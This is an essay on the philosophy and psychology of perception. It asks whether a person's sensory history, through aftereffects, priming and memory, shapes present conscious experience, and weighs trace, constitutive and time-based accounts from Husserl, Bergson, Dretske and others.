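Researchers disagree about whether to call these effects memory, though they often agree about the facts. Squire and colleagues distinguish declarative from nondeclarative memory, much as Schacter distinguished explicit from implicit memory. In these terms, their patients had learned to interpret the images through memory. UC San Diego's *Blanks for the Memory* quotes Squire as calling it "nondeclarative or unconscious memory". But Jonathan Shor, one of the researchers on the more recent Mooney experiments, said in a report by WSN (2026), New York University's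 student newspaper, that the ability does not work like traditional memory, citing the same kind of patients as evidence.

In work on serial dependence, "memory" usually means working memory. When Markov and colleagues describe the perceptual account as independent of memory, they mean that the pull doesn't rely on the store people use to hold a grating in mind. Zerr and colleagues use the word more broadly, and point out that an earlier stimulus must be stored in memory somehow if it affects the present trial. Cicchini and colleagues, who defend the perceptual account, call the trace left by an unreported grating a sensory memory. So it is consistent to say that serial dependence is perceptual and that it involves memory.

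The broad usage of "memory" has the advantage of treating all lasting effects of a stimulus alike. But if they are all memories, then a cone in the retina that has lost sensitivity after bright red light remembers the light. Most researchers would find that odd, though it's hard to justify drawing the line at any particular point between the cone and the hippocampus.

If memory is used in the narrow sense of recall, the claim that history affects experience "beyond memory" is empirical, and the evidence supports it. Unseen motion can make a still grating seem to drift, and an amnesic patient can recognise a dog in an image that once looked like a set of blotches. If memory is used in the broad sense, history could affect experience beyond memory only if the constitutive claim is true.

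The choice of word matters most when someone dismisses these effects as "only memory". If that means people see the present stimulus as they would have without the earlier one and then add something they recall, hidden adaptors and amnesia are counterexamples. If it means only that the nervous system has kept some trace of the past, it is true but gives no reason to think the percept is unchanged.

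## Do the findings show that a conscious state is not fixed by its current input?

The waterfall illusion, the tilt aftereffect and the tones that seem to rise or fall all support the same argument against the input-only claim:

1. A person receives the same stimulus on two occasions, after different sensory histories.
2. The person's experience differs between the two occasions.
3. So the stimulus alone does not fix the experience.

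The argument is valid, and one good case is enough to refute the input-only claim. If the rocks beside the waterfall really do seem to drift, the argument doesn't also need serial dependence to change appearance, or taps on the hand to make dots look fewer. A defender of the input-only claim has to reject a premise in every case or change what "stimulus" means.

The findings support only a modest conclusion, because the current stimulus still largely determines what a person experiences. A vertical line can look tilted by about 3° after adaptation, but it never looks horizontal. Earlier tones determine whether a pair of tones seems to rise or fall only because the pair is already ambiguous.

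### Is the stimulus the same?

No stimulus ever recurs exactly, because the eyes are never quite still and the number of photons reaching them varies at random. But random differences can't explain why people's experience shifts one way after one history and the opposite way after another. The premise would be in doubt only if the history itself changed what reached the senses, as Addams supposed when he attributed the waterfall illusion to eye movements. Thompson's two opposite rotations count against that, and in the experiment with tones the same sounds reached both ears through headphones.

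If "current input" means the light reaching the eye at the moment of the experience, it does not fix the conscious state, simply because perception lags behind the stimulus. White (2020), in *The perceived present*, puts the earliest visual percept that people can report at about 130 to 150 ms after a stimulus appears, by which time a brief flash is over. White (2024), in *The perceptual timescape*, adds that a very brief stimulus can remain visible for up to about 130 ms after it has gone. Any sensible version of the claim that current input fixes experience must allow for this delay.

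Someone could instead count the state of the receptors as part of the input, so that *x* is the signal leaving the cones rather than the light reaching them. Colour afterimages would then no longer be counterexamples if they come from the cones alone, as one recent account claims. The McCollough effect would remain a counterexample because it depends on the orientation of stripes, which a single cone can't register. So would the finding that a photograph can help an amnesic patient name a black-and-white Mooney image months later. A defender who counts the receptors' state as input also accepts a small part of the trace claim, because that state depends on what the receptors received earlier.

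The most interesting reply is to widen *x*, the current input, to cover a whole integration window, so that everything received in the last *W* seconds fixes the present experience. If *W* is half a second, this claim is consistent with the two fused lines, the unseen line whose offset appears in its neighbours, most masking, and the disc that seems to change colour as it moves, because the earlier stimulus in each case falls inside the window.

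A longer window has some support too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes proposals for a "functional moment" of about 30 to 60 ms, within which the brain binds features into one event, and for a "subjective present" of two or three seconds. Evidence for the latter includes how fast people can switch between the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, and even the length of lines of poetry in different cultures. But three seconds is still not enough:

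| Effect | *W* must be longer than |
|---|---|
| Tones that bias a later pair after silence | 32 seconds |
| An ambiguous sphere that keeps its direction across a blank | 40 seconds |
| McCollough effect in people not tested before | nearly 3 months |
| Mooney images after one sight of the original | 5.4 months |

If *W* is five months, the claim is true of more cases, but "current input" then includes everything a person has seen in the past five months, so the claim has become one about history.

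Even a complete record of a person's sensory input might not be enough to determine what they experience now. When the perceived direction of the ambiguous sphere reversed spontaneously, people often kept seeing the new direction, so two runs with the same displays throughout could end in different percepts.

The edge of the window could also move. White (2020) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly experienced a sight and a sound separated by a fixed delay. They gradually came to perceive the two as simultaneous, in some cases at delays of 200 ms or more. So history can affect which events a person perceives as simultaneous, and a definition of the present input based on perceived simultaneity would already depend on the past.

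Finally, a defender could keep *x* narrow and say that the function *f* changes from minute to minute. But something must make *f* change, and if that is the state of the nervous system, the defender is making the trace claim in different notation.

### Is the experience different?

The other way to hold that current input fixes the conscious state is to say that earlier input changes only people's reports. This is a serious possibility for serial dependence, and it is correct for coin values. It is much less plausible for the drifting rocks, which people describe while still looking at them.

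People may also be unable to compare an experience reliably with one they had before the adaptor appeared, since they have to rely on memory. Some aftereffects avoid this problem because they affect only part of the visual field. In Burr and Ross's demonstration, for example, the two halves of the test display contain the same number of dots, and the viewer compares them directly. The viewer's left and right visual fields might always have differed a little, but that difference should not switch sides when the experimenter swaps the adaptors.

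### The constancy hypothesis

The reply that only the judgement changed predates these experiments. In 1922 Kurt Koffka, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described the rule, then accepted by most psychologists, that a sensation is "a direct and definite function of the stimulus". His colleague Wolfgang Köhler had named it the constancy hypothesis. Soares (2026), in *Constancy Hypothesis*, traces its role in psychophysics, which Gustav Fechner began as an attempt to measure sensations. Fechner's law relates the strength of a sensation to the logarithm of the strength of the stimulus, and such a law makes little sense unless a given stimulus reliably produces a given sensation.

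The constancy hypothesis is stronger than the input-only claim, because it applies to each small part of the stimulus separately. As Sundqvist (2007) explains it, when the same stimulation falls on the same small area of a sense organ, the same sense data must appear. If *x*ᵢ is the stimulation at place *i* and *e*ᵢ the sensation there, then

*e*ᵢ = *g*(*x*ᵢ)

and what happens at other places makes no difference. The input-only claim allows the sensation at one place to depend on the whole pattern. The illusion in which surrounding gratings make a central one seem to lean refutes the constancy hypothesis. The input-only claim survives, because the surroundings are part of *x*. Much of the Gestalt evidence was of this kind, about wholes and surroundings, so a person could accept all of it and still think that the whole present stimulus fixes the whole present experience. Only evidence about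 history counts against that.

According to Sundqvist, when observations contradicted the constancy hypothesis, psychologists claimed that the sensation was unchanged but the observer had not noticed it or had misjudged it. Helmholtz's theory of unconscious inference belonged to this tradition. Köhler objected in 1913 that such an inference would have to work on material the person is not conscious of. He also argued that no observation could count against the hypothesis if psychologists could always appeal to unnoticed sensations and unconscious mistakes.

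The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty adopted this criticism in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). Foultier's *Incarnated Meaning and the Notion of Gestalt in Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology* (2015) describes the idea of a Gestalt as a key to Merleau-Ponty's attempt to overcome the opposition between matter and meaning. Merleau-Ponty held that people don't first receive meaningless sensations and then interpret them.

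Unlike the old appeal to errors of judgement, today's appeal to response bias can be tested. Researchers specify what the bias would be, such as answering "left" when unsure, and then look for signs of it in confidence, search performance or the half of the screen where the effect appears. Köhler's complaint applies only when someone keeps invoking a bias after it has failed such tests.

### The same brain with a different past

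Rejecting the input-only claim leaves the trace claim and the constitutive claim. The experiments in the table each hold the stimulus constant, but they can't distinguish between these two claims, because giving people different histories also put their brains in different states. For example, listeners who had just heard tones in one frequency region responded more weakly to sounds in that region.

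| History | Brain state | Example | Trace claim | Constitutive claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Ambiguous tones after different earlier tones | Experience can differ | Experience can differ |
| Same | Different | The same two fused lines, with a magnetic pulse at different times | Experience can differ | Experience can differ |
| Different | Same | None | Experience can't differ | Experience can differ |

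No experimenter has compared a pair of the kind in the last row, and reports could not settle the question even if such a pair existed. Suppose there were an exact physical copy of a listener who has just heard the earlier tones, but the copy has never heard anything. Both are played the ambiguous pair of tones. If a person's brain and present input determine what they do, both will press the key for "rising", and their confidence ratings, pupils and brain recordings will match as well. The trace claim would lead us to expect this, but someone who accepts the constitutive claim would expect the same key presses and could still say that the copy hears something different, or nothing.

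In *Mnemic Phenomena*, Patton (2022) discusses a lecture from Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* that drew on the biologist Richard Semon and the physiologist Ewald Hering. Patton argues that the dispute between Hering and Helmholtz was about how an organism's history influences its present experience, though historians usually describe it as a dispute about inborn and learned abilities. Helmholtz thought that each organism started from a fairly blank slate and had to learn from its surroundings, while Hering and Semon thought that organisms also inherit responses to stimuli.

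Semon called the lasting change that a stimulus leaves in an organism an engram, which is close to what "trace" means here. Russell pointed out that people could observe that a burnt child fears the fire, but nobody had observed an engram. He therefore suggested that psychologists might provisionally treat the past burn itself as part of the immediate cause of the fear, and he called this mnemic causation. Brain damage can destroy memory, but he thought this proved only that the right brain state is necessary for remembering, not that it is enough.

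If mnemic causation were real, the copy might press a different key, because its past lacks one of the causes of the answer. Russell preferred the engram as a working hypothesis, and the evidence for it is much stronger now. Experimenters have recorded changes in the brain's responses after earlier stimuli, and a magnetic pulse to the prefrontal cortex has altered the influence of the previous trial. These results show that the state *s* matters but not that *x* and *s* together are sufficient, so Russell's logical point still holds. But wherever a trace already explains the effect, mnemic causation would add an unnecessary cause.

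The philosophical forms of the constitutive claim are based mostly on how people experience change, and they are not rival explanations of aftereffects.

### Experience that takes time

William James wrote that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". Phillips (2018), in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, gives the example of someone who hears a robin early in the morning and a nightingale late in the evening. The person hears both, but doesn't hear one follow the other, and ordinary memory of the robin would not change this. Similarly, someone who sees where a clock's hour hand is and remembers where it was can know that it has moved, but that is quite different from seeing the second hand move.

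In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), Barry Dainton explains the experience of change by saying that experiences themselves last for a while, a view he calls the extensional model. He imagines five people standing in line with their eyes closed, facing a tennis match. One after another, each opens their eyes for a moment. Together they have five successive glimpses of the game, but nobody sees the ball move. The successive moments of one person's experience differ from these glimpses because each is experienced together with its neighbours. Dainton calls this relation co-consciousness and does not try to explain it by anything more basic.

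Phillips defends a related view because he thinks it best describes how experience seems before anyone theorises about it. When a light turns from red to green, the viewer seems to see red and then green, rather than to have a single momentary experience that represents both. On his account, the experience of a change has the same order as the change itself.

If this is right, hearing the second of two notes is part of a longer experience that includes hearing the first, which is a form of the constitutive claim. But the relevant past is short, and it consists of past experience rather than past stimulation. A minute spent watching the waterfall falls outside it, so Dainton and Phillips would have to explain why the rocks seem to drift by appealing to a trace, as other accounts do.

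In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello raise an objection that concerns the future. They ask the reader to imagine someone looking at a red wall while a perfect duplicate looks at an identical wall in another room. Immediately after noon, a bomb destroys the duplicate. They think the duplicate was surely conscious at noon, since nothing distinguished the two up to and including noon. It would be absurd if a chance event after noon settled whether someone was conscious at noon.

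Consider two assumptions: whether a person is conscious at a given time never depends entirely on what happens later, and the shortest possible experience lasts 0.3 seconds. If both were true, anyone conscious at noon would be having an experience that reached back at least 0.3 seconds before noon. They would have been conscious then too, and the same reasoning would apply to that earlier time. For an 80-year-old, a little over eight billion such steps would lead back past birth, and the argument would continue from there. Since nobody has been conscious forever, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Builes and Impagnatiello reject the minimum length.

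A defender of extended experience can instead give up the other assumption. Builes and Impagnatiello accept that some ordinary properties depend on the future, such as a plane being five minutes from take-off. They object that basic physical properties, such as mass and charge, do not, and that experience is probably more like those. This objection will persuade people who think experience is a fundamental feature of the world. It has less force for someone who thinks experiences are brain processes, since, as Builes and Impagnatiello also note, a neuron can't fire in an instant. If consciousness consists in a process that takes time, it isn't so odd that an interruption can prevent that process from having taken place.

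This reply shows that "present state", like "current input", can cover a shorter or longer period. The trace claim does not require *s* to be the state of the brain at an instant. If *s* covers the last half second of brain activity, an extensionalist could accept that *s* and *x* together fix the experience. The disagreement would then be about how long a stretch of brain activity makes up one experience. It would become a dispute about whether the past matters beyond its traces only if two people could have the same brain activity throughout that stretch and still have different experiences.

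Postdiction seems to bear on this question, because our experience of a disc moving can't keep pace with the display if the apparent movement depends on a second disc that has yet to appear. Dainton answers that the visual system may take time to work out one coherent version of events before it produces any experience. The philosopher Rick Grush replies that all the senses would then have to run late all the time. This is a drawback of Dainton's view but doesn't refute it, and the Lausanne group and Fleming and Michel already accept the delay in their late-formation theories.

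### Husserl and the note just past

The German philosopher Edmund Husserl stated the constitutive claim most clearly. When someone hears the second note of a melody, they must still be aware of the first, or they would hear only separate notes. They can't hear the first as still sounding, or they would hear a chord. They haven't recalled it either, as they might recall a tune from last year, because it never left their awareness. Husserl called this awareness of what has just passed *retention*, and compared it to a comet's tail attached to the perception of the moment.

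For Husserl, a person aware of a succession can't be wrong that a succession of appearances has taken place, though the appearances themselves may be illusory. Phillips stresses this claim, which later philosophers often drop. The claim implies "a constitutive connection" between present and past experience, so nobody could have the first without having had the second. On this view, a physical copy of a listener that came into existence just as the second note sounded could not hear that note as following the first, whatever its brain was doing.

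Most contemporary philosophers who accept something like retention reject this. They regard perceptual experience as a kind of representation, and a representation need not have the properties of what it represents. The word "red" need not be red, and a short brain state could represent two notes in order without lasting as long as the notes. It could also represent a first note that the listener never heard, so on their view the copy hears the melody as the original does.

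Husserl distinguished retention, the awareness of something as just past, from the effects that perception scientists study. He wrote that the reverberation of a violin tone is a faint present tone, quite different from a retained one, and that echoes and afterimages have nothing to do with retention. The green afterimage of a red square is a new sensation caused by the old one, not a retention of the red square. By Husserl's standard, an aftereffect is evidence only of a trace left by earlier stimulation.

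Some experiments do bear on his claim. In 1972, Geldard and Sherrick delivered very brief mechanical taps to people's arms, five at the wrist, five near the elbow and five in between. People felt evenly spaced taps running up the arm rather than three clusters. Psychologists call the illusion the cutaneous rabbit because it feels as if a small animal were hopping along the arm. The second tap landed at the wrist, but people felt it further up the arm, where no tap had yet landed.

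Grush thinks that people first feel the second tap at the wrist. On his account, the brain revises its estimate of the whole sequence as more taps arrive, and people then experience evenly spaced hops and forget the earlier experience. If he is right, a person can be aware of a succession of experiences that never took place, which Husserl ruled out. If the brain instead settles on the hops before the person feels anything, the succession did take place and Husserl's claim stands. The evidence therefore counts against Husserl only if experience is revised rather than formed late, and reports alone have not settled which happens.

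### Bergson's duration

Henri Bergson went further than Husserl, arguing in *Time and Free Will* (1889) that people misdescribe consciousness when they picture it as a row of separate states, like points on a line. In what he called pure duration, states run into one another, and a present state can be separated from earlier ones only "by abstract thought". He gave the example of a shooting star, whose motion we sense as indivisible. Dividing it into positions loses the motion, and adding more positions can't recover it. If no boundary separates present experience from what came before, the past is part of it.

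Gaston Bachelard replied to Bergson in 1932 that only the instant is real, and that duration is "a dust cloud of instants", which people experience as continuous because of how the instants are arranged. Dainton's example of the five people watching tennis illustrates the weakness of this reply, since an arrangement of glimpses is not obviously an experience of anything moving. But Bergson's position is hard to evaluate too, because he thought that describing duration in concepts always distorts it, and so he mostly described what it is not.

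Experiments hardly bear on Bergson's account of duration, because he held that duration can't be measured. If someone showed that the visual system sorts input into windows of 450 ms, Bergson could answer that this is a fact about processing in measurable time, and that we don't experience the windows as such.

### Dretske and the Swampman

Fred Dretske's *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) gives the past a role for a reason unrelated to time or change. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, the book's main thesis is that all mental facts are representational facts, and that all representational facts are facts about informational functions. On this view, a system represents something when it has the function of carrying information about it.

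For example, two identical gauges may be installed, one in a boiler to indicate pressure and the other in an oven to indicate temperature. Their needles may stand at the same angle, but they represent different things because people installed them for different purposes. The senses got their jobs through natural selection, because ancestors whose senses carried useful information left more offspring. So what a brain state represents depends on how the system evolved, and if the way things look to a person is a matter of what their senses represent, their experience depends on that history too.

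McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, contrasts Dretske's view with Husserl's, on which being about something is an intrinsic feature of experience. Husserl relied on first-person reflection and linked present experience to the few moments before it, whereas Dretske linked it to a history that may be millions of years long and that no one could discover by attending to what they see.

The standard objection comes from a thought experiment, and *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) quotes two versions of it. In Millikan's own, from 1984, randomly moving molecules happen to form an exact physical double of the reader. Donald Davidson's 1987 version is the source of the name Swampman, and he concluded that his replica could not recognise his friends because it had never met them. Both philosophers concluded that the double would have no thoughts. Their arguments were about meaning and belief,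 where this conclusion is at least arguable, but many people find it incredible that the double would have no experience. Its eyes work, its visual cortex responds to the rocks, and it says that they are drifting. On Dretske's view, its senses have no functions because it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so nothing looks any way to it.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the opponents' argument that something is wrong with any theory that makes mental content depend on selection and learning, because Swampman obviously has mental content. Dretske accepted that Swampman has none, and thought that intuitions about so improbable a creature should not decide the matter. This reply is fair for beliefs but weaker for pain or colour, where it is harder to see why a difference in ancestry should determine whether there is any experience at all.

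The experiments on adaptation and priming do not test Dretske's view, because all the participants had the same evolutionary history in the relevant respects. The view easily accommodates the results, though. When someone sees the rocks drift after watching a waterfall, adaptation has put a system whose function is to indicate motion into the state that normally indicates upward motion. The system's function stays the same from one minute to the next, so the change in *s* alone explains the illusion. Builes and Impagnatiello cite Adam Pautz (2021) for an empirical argument that experience depends on the brain and not on external factors such as evolutionary history, but a correlation between brain and experience in people with normal ancestors can't show what a creature without such ancestors would experience.

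### Do short brain states suffice?

The strongest rivals to the constitutive positions are views on which a brief brain state is enough for an experience. Geoffrey Lee, in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, argues that experiences of change are "temporally unstructured atoms". They take a short time, as all brain processes do, but none of their parts is itself an experience. His main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is that information about what a person perceived a moment ago can affect later processing only if it is still in the brain. If the brain must gather information about the recent past into one state to use it, that state can carry the whole content of the experience, and the earlier phases contribute nothing further.

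The brain does seem to store information in this way, and every trace in the earlier experiments is an example. But the argument doesn't show that this is the only kind of processing behind the experience of change. Some neuroscientists think that slow waves of brain activity, themselves spread out over time, join successive stimuli, which would fit Dainton's view better. General theories of consciousness offer little help, because most concern processes shorter than about 300 ms. One of them, integrated information theory, implies that consciousness is a series of snapshots, each lasting about a tenth of a second.

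Builes and Impagnatiello go further than Lee and defend *time-slice internalism*, on which a person's basic experiences at an instant depend only on their intrinsic physical state at that instant. Earlier events can affect these experiences only through the traces they have left in that state. This is the strictest form of the trace claim, and its hardest problem is explaining how anyone could see something move.

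The waterfall illusion may support the view that a momentary experience can present motion. After someone watches a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to flow upwards without getting any higher. The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin suggests that one mechanism in the brain registers pure motion while another tracks changes of place. Simon Prosser builds on this in his theory of dynamic snapshots, which holds that a momentary experience can present an object as moving without representing it at two places, much as it can present an object as red. On that theory, the pure motion experienced in the aftereffect is part of every experience of motion.

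The waterfall illusion gives the theory only limited support. The mechanisms for perceiving motion and position may be less separate than the theory requires, since Nishida and Johnston reported in 1999 that motion signals influence where a pattern appears to be. Critics such as McKenna add that the rocks still seem to flow for some length of time, even though they don't seem to change position, and that this sense of duration needs explaining. Motion is also only one kind of change. Nobody has found a similar mechanism for hearing one note of a melody give way to another, and no single moment of that experience contains anything like a pure impression of succession.
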